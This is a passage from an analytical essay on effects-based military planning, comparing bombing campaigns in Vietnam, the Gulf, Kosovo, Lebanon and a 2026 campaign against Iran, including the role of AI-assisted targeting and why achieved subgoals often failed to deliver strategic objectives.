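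The result of the first version is hard to reconcile with the published estimates. Market restrictions cost $400 million on average, while doing nothing has an expected cost of about $315 million, from a 50% chance of an attack that does about $630 million of damage. Calculated the same way, sharing intelligence costs about $250 million in total, so it should usually have beaten market restrictions even in the first version, where the attacker could not choose. The study is therefore weak evidence that modelling the attacker's choice changes the best policy. Vonk and colleagues also compared their findings with earlier models, not with the results of real attacks.

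### When the model of the response is wrong

Björkegren and colleagues warn that a rule built on wrong assumptions about how people respond could do much worse than an ordinary one. Misjudging the costs of manipulation may be less serious. In a 2020 simulation, a robust rule had a squared error of 1.9 when the researchers knew the true costs. The error rose to 10.8 when they assumed costs twice as high and ignored connections between behaviours, compared with 3,961 for an ordinary rule.

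Measuring those costs took months of payments to volunteers, which few organisations could repeat. Asking people is easier but less reliable. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and research staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers correlated with the measured costs at 0.75, but were too low.

Hypothetical questions produced the opposite error. In the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the survey estimate for the cost of changing outgoing texts is 3.8, compared with 0.035 from the experiment. The researchers still calculated that a robust rule for income based on the survey would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement expected from one based on the measured costs, but that a survey-based rule for intelligence would bring no improvement.

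An organisation can also learn how hard people find it to change their behaviour by trying a series of rules and watching how they respond, as *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) proposes. A lender with thousands of applicants can do this, but an air force can't try dozens of bombing plans on one cabinet, and each attempt would change the cabinet's situation. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same pattern of data, but a government that bought generators during the first blackout will not respond the same way to the second.

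Opponents may also invent moves that the model does not list. Vonk's definition of a game includes a set of available actions for each player, so the analyst must specify these actions before solving the game. Suppose an ally lays a power cable to the capital and cuts the government's cost of holding out to 3. The government will now refuse talks even with the guarantee, and the planners could not have predicted this from the original table. Developers train game-playing agents against varied opponents partly to prepare them for unfamiliar strategies, but the rules of the game still fix the legal moves.

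### What the critics of EBO would answer

Kelly and Kilcullen could accept the Kenyan result but deny that it applies to war. The researchers studied more than a thousand people, could repeat their trials every week, and knew that participants wanted the money. An air force faces a single cabinet and may not know what its ministers value most. American forces in Somalia misread how Aideed would interpret restraint. Planners who made the same mistake in a causal game would enter the wrong utilities for their opponent and calculate the wrong response.

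The Kenyan participants also had nothing to gain by making the researchers' predictions fail, but a government under attack might secretly buy generators, or exaggerate its willingness to suffer so that the attacker gives up. *The mathematical machinery of causal inference* (2025) warns that adversaries can engineer the correlations that intelligence analysts rely on.

Supporters of response models can reply that a rough prediction is often enough to improve a decision. In the four-link chain, planners who expected no response gave the bombing a 0.23 chance of bringing talks, when the real chance was 0.03. Suppose they had foreseen only part of the response, with the chance that the city stays dark falling to 0.5 and the chance that pressure leads to talks falling to 0.35. Their forecast would have been

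0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.0998, or about 0.10.

This is still three times too high, but it is low enough for the planners to prefer guaranteeing the leaders' safety, which had a 0.20 chance of success. The reply works because the planners misjudged only the size of the response. If they expected the blackout to turn residents against their leaders and it united them instead, the model could make the planners more confident in the wrong plan.

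## Did reaching the intended effects win wars? From Vietnam to Lebanon

The four explanations of drift make different predictions about what happens in a war.

| Cause of drift | When drift should occur | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor causal models | Planners misunderstand how the adversary's systems work | Drift in a campaign whose planners knew those systems well |
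| Adaptive opponents | The plan depends on people's choices, however good the analysis | Planners who regularly change a government's behaviour as they intended |
| Bad measures | Commanders pursue a number that leaves out something important | Drift although commanders were watching the right signs |
| Responses left out of the plan | The adversary's response was foreseeable, but planners did not consider it | Planners who did consider the response and still got it wrong |

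More than one explanation can be right about the same war. Vietnam, the Gulf, Kosovo and Lebanon are useful for comparing the explanations because in all four wars the attackers reached many of their subgoals, but the results were very different.

### Vietnam, 1965 to 1968

The United States wanted South Vietnam to survive as a non-communist state, so it needed North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency there. In the South, American commanders tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than the communists could replace them. In the North, they began limited air strikes in March 1965 and gradually increased them, hoping to convince Hanoi's leaders that worse would follow unless they gave up.

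Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's office tracked the Vietnam War statistically. Kelly and Kilcullen describe a computer model that turned a wide range of data into measures of effectiveness, which the office used to judge progress and direct forces. McNamara also spoke of using military action to "send messages" to North Vietnam, other communist countries and America's allies. Kelly and Kilcullen consider this the most advanced historical example of effects-based operations (EBO), although nobody called it that at the time.

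Body counts became the war's best-known measure because there was no front line to show who was winning. But they leave out recruitment. An army that loses 100,000 soldiers a year and recruits 120,000 still grows. Communist troops could also limit their losses by choosing when to fight and by withdrawing into Laos or Cambodia. American officers knew that headquarters judged them by the count, so they had a reason to exaggerate it. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed American generals who had served in Vietnam, and most of those who replied said body counts were often inflated.

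Even accurate counts would have been misleading. Davis cites estimates of about 2.5 million combat casualties for the communist side over the whole war, compared with about 1 million for South Vietnam and the United States together, yet the communists won. About 50,000 of their troops took part in the Tet offensive of early 1968 and suffered heavy losses, but the offensive greatly damaged American support for the war.

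The bombing of the North often failed at the first step in the causal chain, which was to destroy the target. Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft flew more than 350 strike sorties against a single bridge at Thanh Hoa, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (Watts and Keaney, 1993). The strikes often made the bridge unusable for a while but never brought it down. In 1972, aircraft with laser-guided bombs brought it down in 26 sorties.

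Some American airmen have argued that bombing could have won the Vietnam War if the United States had started with something like its intense eleven-day campaign of December 1972, just before the peace agreement. Watts and Keaney reply that the 1972 campaign had a much narrower objective, a settlement that would let American troops leave. They doubt that destroying any set of targets in North Vietnam would have made its leaders give up the South. They cite the historian Andrew Krepinevich, who saw no evidence that even an American occupation of the North would have turned out better than the French one of 1946.

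The body counts are good evidence that bad measures cause drift from the real objective. The gradual bombing complicates the case for having planners model the other side's response, because McNamara's strategists had tried to. They drew on deterrence theorists such as Thomas Schelling, who had analysed how limited force and the threat of more could change an opponent's calculations. But Hanoi wanted total victory and was willing to suffer far more for it than the strategists had assumed.

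### The Gulf War, 1991

The United States and its allies wanted to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and to destroy Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. They freed Kuwait in 43 days, with a ground offensive in the last few. Their aircraft attacked nearly every part of the Iraqi state before and during that offensive, so the war offers an unusual chance to compare kinds of target. Davis drew up a scorecard, based largely on Watts and Keaney's findings.

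| Target | Result of the attacks | What limited the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The national grid soon shut down | The government and army switched to backup power |
| Oil | Refining capacity fell by 94% | About 80% of the fuel at refineries and large depots survived |
| Bridges | All the important bridges to the south fell | The Iraqis found other ways across |
| Leaders and communications | Communications became much worse | Baghdad never completely lost touch with its army in Kuwait |
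| Nuclear programme | Bombs damaged most of the known sites | Most of the sites were unknown, and the Iraqis moved equipment and fuel |
| Scud missiles | Iraq fired fewer missiles | The launchers moved, hid and used decoys |

Electricity was an almost ideal target because it depended on a few large plants that the Iraqis could not move or easily repair, and planners only wanted to shut it down until the war was over. About 280 strikes were enough. Capacity fell by 55% on the first day and by 88% within about three weeks. Planners had also hoped that the blackout would encourage people in Baghdad to overthrow Saddam Hussein, but the strikes had much less of the intended effect on people's behaviour than on the power supply.

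The 94% figure for oil measures Iraq's capacity to refine fuel, but its tanks ran on fuel that had already been refined. Shutting down the refineries would have stopped the Iraqi army only once its stocks ran out, and the war probably ended before then.

The attacks on Iraq's nuclear programme show how a measure of success can mislead when nobody knows how many sites there are. On the eve of the war, the planners had listed only two nuclear targets, a uranium mine and the research centre at Al Tuwaitha. By the end of the war the list contained eight, and American intelligence judged that five were destroyed, two were damaged and one still worked. United Nations inspectors then found 21 sites. The planners could therefore report success against seven of eight targets, or 88%, when they had hit only about a third of the sites.

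The Iraqis had prepared for these attacks since 1981, when Israel bombed one of their reactors. They worked on three methods of enriching uranium at once, dispersed the buildings and hid what they could. During the war they moved reactor fuel to pits in farmland near Al Tuwaitha. Watts and Keaney concluded that the bombing had merely "inconvenienced" the programme.

The hunt for Scud missiles went even worse by its own measure. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, but Iraq probably had only 30 or so, and at least 19 survived. Watts and Keaney could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one. The aircrews had probably hit fuel trucks and decoys, and inspectors on the ground could not tell some of the decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards. Still, Iraq's missile fire fell from an average of 4.7 a day in the first week to 1.5 a day after that, perhaps because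 the aircraft kept its launch crews on the move. The coalition achieved its main objective, which was to keep Israel out of the war, despite missing the subgoal of destroying the launchers.

Watts and Keaney found that bombing generally achieved less the more easily a target system could hide and adapt. They also found that success tended to come quickly or not at all, because a system that survived the first attacks had time to adjust. Critics of EBO would expect this, since they accept the method for closed systems but reject it for adaptive ones.

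But Watts and Keaney treat the Iraqi responses as something that could have been foreseen. They fault the planners for not thinking through what the Iraqis could do to protect the weapons they valued most. The same planners had correctly expected Iraq's air force not to put up a serious fight, and had predicted how its air defences would react to decoys on the first night. The planners seem to have done best where they asked how the Iraqis would respond.

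Historians disagree about how much of the victory to credit to these attacks. General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief of staff, believed that air power had defeated an army in the field for the first time. However, only about 15% of the strikes on ground targets were aimed at the power stations, leaders, weapons programmes and similar targets that interested theorists like Warden, while most fell on the Iraqi army. The U.S. General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the war highly successful and decisive in *Operation Desert Storm Air War* (1996), but concluded in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) that the Pentagon and manufacturers had overstated the performance of several advanced weapons.

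Conditions were also nearly ideal for an air force. The Iraqi army sat in open desert, had no powerful ally to resupply it, and faced hundreds of thousands of troops ready to attack whatever survived the bombing.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO went to war with Serbia to stop the repression of ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Daalder and O'Hanlon explain in *Winning Ugly* (2000) that NATO was asking only for Albanian autonomy and had even offered to disarm the Albanians' rebel army, so a long bombing campaign seemed disproportionate and therefore unlikely. According to Davis, almost all of NATO's leaders expected Slobodan Milosevic to give in at once, but he took 78 days to do so.

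*The Conflict over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001) examines why Milosevic held out and then gave in. He had built his career on Kosovo and could have lost power if he gave it up without a fight. He also expected the bombing to be short and light, Russia to support him, and civilian deaths to turn the European public against the war.

Milosevic's forces adapted by dispersing their tanks and artillery, hiding them under trees and in underground shelters, or parking them among civilians, and most of these weapons survived. They also drove some 700,000 people out of Kosovo. Milosevic hoped the expulsions would make the bombing look counterproductive, and for weeks NATO failed to stop the disaster it had set out to prevent. But seeing the refugees made NATO's governments more determined to continue.

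NATO dropped most of its weapons on purely military targets, and Hosmer thinks these strikes put little pressure on Milosevic. Many of the barracks and depots were empty. Attacks on bridges, factories and the power grid mattered more. At first the bombing made Serbs rally around their government. After a month or so, they grew tired of air-raid alarms and worried about their jobs and the coming winter, and opposition politicians called for a settlement. By June, Milosevic could fairly safely make a concession that might have brought him down in March.

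This is close to the causal chain in the blackout example, but the last link held partly because Serb leaders overestimated NATO's freedom to bomb. According to Hosmer, Milosevic settled mainly because he feared much heavier bombing if he refused. Serb leaders believed that NATO was already attacking civilians on purpose and was free to destroy the whole country. In fact, NATO's commanders were complaining about how many targets their governments would not let them hit. Hosmer thinks the war might have lasted longer if the Serbs had known this.

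Others give more weight to the threat of an invasion or to Russia, which eventually backed NATO's main demands. Hosmer treats the invasion as a lesser worry, because NATO would have needed two or three months to assemble the troops. Mattis cites Kosovo as a case where precision bombing alone was ineffective. Nobody has documents that settle what Milosevic's reasons were. Hosmer relied on public statements, interviews and what Serb officials did, and admits that any conclusion about those reasons is partly speculative.

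Some airmen think that bombing Belgrade hard from the first night would have ended the war in a quarter to a third of the time, or about 20 to 26 days. Hosmer doubts this, because Russia had not yet changed its position and leaders who had already lost most of what they valued might have seen little reason to give in. The allies would not have agreed to such attacks at the start anyway.

The war is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, because NATO did change a government's behaviour by attacking its economy. But NATO's original forecast was badly wrong, and the campaign succeeded only after the allies added new targets and won Russia over, so the war does not show that anyone could have calculated the result beforehand.

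### Lebanon, 2006

On 12 July 2006, fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, attacked two Israeli army vehicles near the border. They killed three soldiers and captured two, according to RAND. Israel's government went to war to get the two men back, stop Hezbollah's rockets and drive the group away from the border.

Only months earlier, Israel's army had approved a new doctrine that drew on EBO and on systemic operational design, an Israeli planning method. Planners were supposed to create a "cognitive perception of defeat" (quoted by Mattis) in the enemy. The army had no direct way to tell whether it was getting closer to this goal, as it could when the goal was to destroy a bridge. *We Were Caught Unprepared*, a study for the U.S. Army (Matthews, 2008), reports that some supporters of the doctrine believed precise air attacks could paralyse an enemy with little or no help from ground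 troops.

Israeli aircraft destroyed many of Hezbollah's longer-range missiles early in the war and flattened much of its headquarters district in Beirut. But Hezbollah fired nearly 4,000 rockets into Israel, most of them short-range weapons that small teams could hide and launch quickly. It fired about 250 on 13 August, the day before the ceasefire.

Hezbollah had planned for this kind of war. In an analysis that the Israeli research institute INSS published soon afterwards, Kulick argues that the group assumed Israel would rely on precise firepower and that Israeli society could not stand a long war. It therefore set out to keep hitting Israeli towns for as long as possible, even under massive bombardment. Israel's planners tried to change what Hezbollah believed, but the group only needed to keep launching rockets. The planners could have expected this, because Hezbollah had also kept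 firing through Israeli bombing campaigns in 1993 and 1996.

Mattis called over-reliance on EBO one of the main causes of what he regarded as Israel's defeat. The Strategy Bridge's *Thinking Critically* objects that Matthews, one of Mattis's sources, concentrates too much on the doctrine. Israel's ground forces had many other problems. The Middle East Forum's *How Israel Bungled the Second Lebanon War* reports that only some special forces had trained for southern Lebanon, and that intelligence chiefs had not passed on what they knew about Hezbollah's positions there. To save money, the army had also left most of its tanks without a system for stopping missiles. These failures would have hurt an army with any doctrine, but EBO may have made some of them worse, because generals who expect aircraft to win a war have less reason to spend money on tanks.

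Lambeth (2012), in the *Naval War College Review*, puts more of the blame on Israel's leaders. They announced goals that no amount of force acceptable to Israelis and the outside world could have achieved, and then failed to lower the public's expectations.

The government-appointed Winograd Commission reached a similar conclusion in its final report on the war in January 2008. The army had found no effective response to the rockets, and political and military leaders had gone to war without choosing between a short, hard blow and a large ground operation. For weeks they relied on bombing and small raids, then began a major ground offensive just as the United Nations was agreeing on a ceasefire. By this account, Israel's subgoals stopped serving its objective partly because its leaders had never settled on an objective they could achieve.

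Even the war's result is disputed. The foreword to Matthews's study describes the war as at best a stalemate for Israel. The captured soldiers had died, and Israel got their bodies back only in 2008, in exchange for prisoners. But the border stayed mostly quiet after the war until October 2023, and some Israelis credit the bombing with deterring Hezbollah. During those years Hezbollah also built up a much larger stock of rockets. The war could be called a partial success if the aim was a quiet border, but it failed if the aim was to disarm Hezbollah.

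### How much four wars can prove

None of these wars has a control group, such as a 1991 war without the attacks on the power grid or a 2006 war with better-trained infantry and the same doctrine. Some objectives also required bigger concessions than others. NATO wanted Milosevic to give up control of a province, while the United States wanted Hanoi to abandon the unification of its country. NATO's objective might have been easier to achieve with any method of planning.

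Both sides in the EBO debate also choose examples that suit their case. Kelly and Kilcullen discuss Vietnam, the Dardanelles and the bombing of Germany, and present all three as failures. Carpenter and Andrews rely on the Gulf and Kosovo. Davis says that commanders used long-range weapons inefficiently through most of the Kosovo war because of how they had to run the campaign. A supporter can therefore credit EBO with the victory and blame political interference for the war lasting 78 days.

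The EBO label is just as flexible. Deptula wrote "effects" into the plan for the 1991 Gulf War, and the Israeli army put the ideas into its doctrine, but McNamara was planning the war in Vietnam before anyone had written the doctrine down. Kelly and Kilcullen can fairly say that his methods resembled EBO, but Vietnam can't show what happens when planners follow it as a doctrine.

Studying more wars would be of limited help. Suppose planning from effects raised the chance of winning from 40% to 60%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need nearly 100 campaigns planned that way and as many planned differently. No one has a list of that many campaigns, let alone comparable ones.

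Comparisons within one war are more informative. In 1991 the same planners sent the same aircraft against Iraq's power grid, nuclear programme and Scuds in the same few weeks, so differences in weapons, leadership or political will can't easily explain why the results differed so much. Among the four, the Gulf War is therefore the best evidence that adaptation limits what bombing can do. Adaptation is not the only possible explanation, though. The planners knew much more about the grid than about the nuclear programme, which was hard to hit both because the Iraqis moved it and because the planners had never known where most of it was.

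### Pape's comparison of air campaigns

The political scientist Robert Pape compared a larger number of cases in *Bombing to Win* (1996). As Just Security summarises the book, Pape examined more than 30 air campaigns and distinguished four ways in which bombing might make a government give in:

- Punishment makes the population suffer.
- Risk raises the damage gradually, so that leaders fear what is still to come.
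- Denial convinces leaders that their military strategy cannot succeed.
- Decapitation kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces.

Denial had by far the best record. The gradual bombing of North Vietnam was a clear example of a risk strategy. Planners who hoped a blackout would turn Baghdad against Saddam Hussein were combining punishment with an attack on his rule.

Pape's result fits the idea that long chains of human reactions are fragile. Punishment works only if people blame their own government, dare to pressure it and succeed. Denial works through the adversary's army, so an attacker can observe more of the links in the chain. But denial still depends on the adversary's leaders, who must recognise that their strategy has failed and prefer a settlement to defeat.

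Some strategies are also much harder to deny than others. Pape argued that bombing worked better against North Vietnam in 1972 because Hanoi had by then sent a conventional army south, with tanks that needed fuel and ammunition. The guerrillas of 1965 had needed few supplies. Hezbollah's strategy in 2006 required only rockets and people to fire them, and in the 2026 campaign Iran could deter ships just by remaining able to threaten them.

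Critics such as Barry Watts, who had worked on the Gulf War survey, questioned how Pape coded the cases. Most campaigns combine several kinds of pressure, so the researcher must decide which one produced the result. Pape attributes Japan's surrender in 1945 mainly to its military position, which blockade and the threat of invasion had made hopeless. But Davis treats the atomic bombs as one of the most dramatic examples of changing a government's decision.

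The same difficulty appears in Hosmer's comparison of Kosovo with five other conflicts, including Japan in 1945 and Iraq in 1991. Hosmer argues that leaders in all six settled more because they feared further damage than because of the damage they had already suffered. Pape would call that risk, but Hosmer also finds that the leaders in all six faced stalemate or defeat on the battlefield, which Pape would call denial.

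With so few cases, these choices can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher counts 10 denial campaigns, of which 6 succeeded, and 20 others, of which 3 succeeded. Denial then has a success rate of 60%, against 15% for everything else. If a second researcher decides that three of the denial successes were really due to fear of further punishment and moves them to the other group, the rates become 43% and 26%. Denial still has the higher rate, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

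## Did faster, AI-assisted targeting close the gap? Iran in 2026

Advocates of better causal models could blame the disappointing results of earlier air wars on a lack of information. In 1991, for example, American planners knew of fewer than half of Iraq's nuclear sites. By 2026 the United States had far more data on its enemies, and AI that could search it in seconds. The air campaign that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest recent test of whether data and speed can prevent drift.

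The first phase lasted about 40 days, until a ceasefire in April. In July President Trump declared the ceasefire over, although CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026) reported that talks would continue. By then the war centred on the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf that had carried a fifth of the world's oil. In September Iran said it had attacked 10 ships after American forces sank five Iranian oil tankers, according to Oman Observer's *Iran and US hit tankers in biggest wave of attacks on shipping* (2026).

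Later that month, negotiators discussed a deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade of Iran. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) reported that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. The talks had stalled by late November, and in the week to 1 December oil flows through the strait were about 48% of their pre-war level, according to Iran International's *Shipowners increase oil transfers to avoid Iranian attacks* (2026).

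### What the AI did

The main AI system in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how an operator uses it. Image-recognition models scan video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The operator checks the label, compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

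Palantir had also built Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, into Maven. Language models let analysts query the system in plain language and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Accounts of Claude's role in the war differ. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on the Washington Post and the Guardian, describes Claude as part of a system that suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helped Maven's other parts work together but did not itself recommend targets. Both accounts could be right if other models in Maven produced the recommendations.

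In either case, the AI supported decisions that people made. Political and military leaders set the objectives, and Pentagon policy required people to select every target. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk when it refused to drop that restriction and another on mass domestic surveillance. The campaign therefore isn't evidence of how an autonomous AI agent would pursue a military objective. No public account describes AI predicting how Iran's leaders would respond to the bombing, although a former Maven official told an interviewer that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.

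American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the software. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the forces were working from a target list that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had long maintained. With a list already prepared, the number of targets hit in a day depends largely on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. Exercises in 2023 and 2024 are better evidence of Maven's effect. In them, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

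The pace in Iran slowed to between 300 and 500 targets a day after the tenth day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, and CSIS thinks planners were probably also running out of listed targets. New ones take time to find and check. The American total over 38 days was reportedly more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day.

Defense One also cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who described the targeting process. In his account, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets. Specialists match weapons to the targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and strategists turn the database into a war plan. Effects-based planners would work in the opposite order, from the objective to the targets. Joshi saw operational excellence in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets with the aims of the war. Faster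 targeting can't supply that mechanism. In the four-link chain, even perfecting the physical steps raised the chance of talks only slightly.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. Defense One reports that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

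Nobody has established publicly how much AI contributed to the mistake. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since the officials named it as one cause among several. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. Members of Congress demanded the review's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

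Defense One argues that Maven moved targets through the process faster than people could check them, whereas CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The missing detail is when the school became a target. If it had been on Central Command's list for years, analysts had plenty of time to correct the record, and wartime haste explains little. If the software proposed it shortly before the attack, haste is a more likely cause.

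A simple count of targets struck would record the attack on the school as a success and leave out any damage it did to the rest of the campaign. According to Just Security, an American strike on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad killed hundreds of civilians in 1991, and the consequences hampered attacks near the city centre for the rest of that war.

### What the strikes destroyed and what survived

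On 8 April General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that American forces had achieved their three military objectives. The objectives were to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and its defence industry, so that Iran could not rebuild its ability to project power beyond its borders. *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026), from FDD's Long War Journal, compares Caine's figures with what Iran could still do.

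| Target | Result that Caine reported | What Iran still had |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Over 80% of missile facilities "gone" | Perhaps a third to more than half of its missiles, and 20–50% of the launchers |
| Attack drones | About 800 storage sites and every Shahed drone factory hit | Perhaps as many as half of its drones |
| Navy | 90% of the regular fleet sunk | Half of the Revolutionary Guards' small attack boats |
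| Naval mines | Over 95% destroyed | Possibly more than 200 mines |
| Air defences | About 80% of systems destroyed | An unknown mix of the remaining systems |
| Command posts | More than 2,000 destroyed | Enough control to order retaliatory strikes |
| Nuclear industry | Nearly 80% hit | Its stock of highly enriched uranium |

The figures for drone and nuclear sites count attacks, so they are measures of performance. A bombed factory may have lost only part of its roof. Caine's figures for missile sites combined destroyed, damaged and buried sites, and Iran was already digging out buried missile bunkers by early April.

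The percentages also give every item of a kind equal weight. If the surviving fifth of Iran's air defences included its best mobile launchers, those defences could still threaten expensive aircraft. Iran shot down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack aircraft. In early April, observers photographed American B-52 bombers carrying what looked like long-range cruise missiles, which suggests commanders still did not want to fly the bombers over some parts of the country.

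Iran's launches, which show what it was actually doing, fell steeply after the first four days. But CSIS points out that Iran may have been rationing its missiles and protecting its launchers, so weapons losses may not explain the whole fall. The remaining launches were enough to keep damaging energy facilities in the Gulf.

### What became of the objectives

The Trump administration also announced wider objectives at different times. It wanted to stop Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon, end Iranian support for militias abroad and give Iranians a chance to take over their government. On 6 March Trump called for "unconditional surrender". Iran negotiated instead, and the militias kept fighting. Hezbollah alone fired over 6,500 rockets at Israel between 2 March and early April.

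The plan to change Iran's government had its most dramatic success on the opening night, when Israeli missiles killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader. His son Mojtaba, whom Just Security describes as at least as hardline, soon succeeded him. The Revolutionary Guards, a powerful force separate from Iran's regular military, kept their authority and may have gained more. Killing Khamenei also used up the attackers' greatest leverage before bargaining began. It gave the surviving leaders reason to believe they were fighting for their lives, so they would have had little reason to trust a guarantee of their safety like the one in the blackout example.

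The nuclear objective was harder to check. Iran kept its highly enriched uranium, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called on it to hand the stock over after the ceasefire. By August, outsiders still could not verify where large amounts of it were. Aircraft can't confirm this, because international inspectors need to examine the material on the ground. Trump had said American strikes in June 2025 "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability, yet within a year his administration cited the nuclear programme as a reason for another war. Since uranium can be moved and hidden, the share of nuclear buildings hit is a poor measure of how close Iran is to a bomb.

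Ships could pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz before the war. Iran closed the strait after the bombing began, and reopening it became one of Washington's main demands. In October Central Command said it had helped Gulf countries export 1.5 billion barrels of oil through the strait since the summer, according to The New Indian Express' *Tankers struck in Hormuz, as Iran says held talks with mediator Qatar* (2026). Current flows as a share of pre-war flows are a better measure of effectiveness, because a running total can't fall even when traffic is getting worse.

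### How Iran adapted

Iran kept fighting after losing its leaders, probably because it had authorized local commanders to act on their own. It also kept or rebuilt some central control. The day after strikes on its petrochemical plants at Asaluyeh, it attacked a Saudi petrochemical complex at Jubail and called this retaliation. FDD's Long War Journal infers that leaders could still find out what the attackers had hit, choose a matching target and get an order to their forces.

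Iran also widened the war to targets that American aircraft could not easily protect. In the first three weeks, nearly 70% of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or specific oil facilities. Iran used mines, small boats and shore-launched missiles against shipping. These weapons are cheap and easy to disperse, and Iran could replace them fairly quickly.

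A few such weapons can stop a lot of traffic. Suppose a tanker's owner earns $1 million from a voyage through the strait but would lose $100 million if an attack destroyed the ship and its cargo. The voyage is worth the risk only if the chance of losing the ship is below about 1%.

| Share of the threat destroyed | Chance of losing the ship | Does the owner send it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | No |
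| 50% | 5% | No |
| 80% | 2% | No |
| 95% | 0.5% | Yes |

In this example, destroying 80% of the threat would look like impressive progress but would not bring back any ships. The numbers are invented. Real shipowners differ in their insurance, profits and willingness to take risks, so traffic would recover gradually as the danger fell. But much of the benefit would still come from destroying the last few weapons, which are usually the hardest to find.

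By December, Iranian attack boats were allegedly hiding among smugglers' speedboats off Oman. Arab Times' *Iranian Regime Hides Attack Boats Among Smugglers to Strike Tankers Off Oman* (2026), citing Reuters, reports 21 attacks in 50 days. That is one every two or three days, although Dominican Republic Post's *Is Iran using Oman cove smugglers as cover for attacks on Hormuz* (2026) describes attacks in these waters as near-daily.

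Iran's opponents adapted too. By June, the American military had overseen scores of secret ship-to-ship oil transfers at the edge of the strait. The Straits Times' *US oil transfers use Iranian smuggling tactic* (2026) describes how the military used drones and helicopters to guide convoys to waiting tankers. Later the Americans escorted ships through the strait and said they had cleared the mines from its main routes. Shipowners increasingly moved cargoes between several tankers to reduce their exposure to attack. According to Iran International, the share of the strait's oil transferred twice in this way rose from 8% in September to about 11% over the next two months.

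Critics of effects-based operations (EBO) would expect Iran's adaptation to defeat the plan, but that adaptation was foreseeable. According to Just Security, American military leaders anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but political leaders rejected the premise. If so, the political leaders had a useful forecast and did not act on it. This fits the view that drift comes from leaving likely responses out of a plan better than the view that nobody can predict them. More data would not have helped much unless it had changed the political leaders' minds.

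### Other explanations for the result

The objectives kept changing. Official military aims concentrated on Iran's weapons, security forces, nuclear programme and support for militias, while some political statements suggested regime change, and reopening the strait became more important later. A planner can't work back from an objective that changes every few weeks. But this does not explain every failure, since the nuclear programme was among the official aims and the uranium remained unaccounted for.

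A second possibility is that the United States committed too little to the war. By August, officials were worried about dwindling stocks of munitions and interceptors, and the bombing had become a series of bursts and pauses that gave Iran time to recover. In the early weeks, however, success against Iran's air defences had eased one shortage, because aircraft could fly closer to their targets and use bombs costing less than $100,000 instead of missiles costing about $3.5 million each. More bombs would also have done little to locate the uranium. The argument is stronger if the shortage was of ground troops, escort ships or inspectors. Just Security notes that no follow-on operation was ready to exploit the confusion of the opening days.

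Caine and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the campaign had achieved its military objectives. It did sharply reduce Iran's missile force, navy and weapons industry, which counts as success if the aim was only to weaken them. But Caine and Cooper both described the aim as destroying them and leaving Iran unable to project power beyond its borders, and the attacks on shipping and Gulf states show that the campaign did not achieve this. FDD's Long War Journal said those aims were probably unrealistic with the forces and strategies the United States used.

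The war is also unfinished. The American blockade is severely damaging Iran's economy, and Iran might yet reopen the strait or give up its uranium in return for relief. Analysts would then have to divide the credit between the bombing and the blockade, much as they still debate how much the bombing achieved in Kosovo.

### Was the causal theory wrong, or was there no clear objective?

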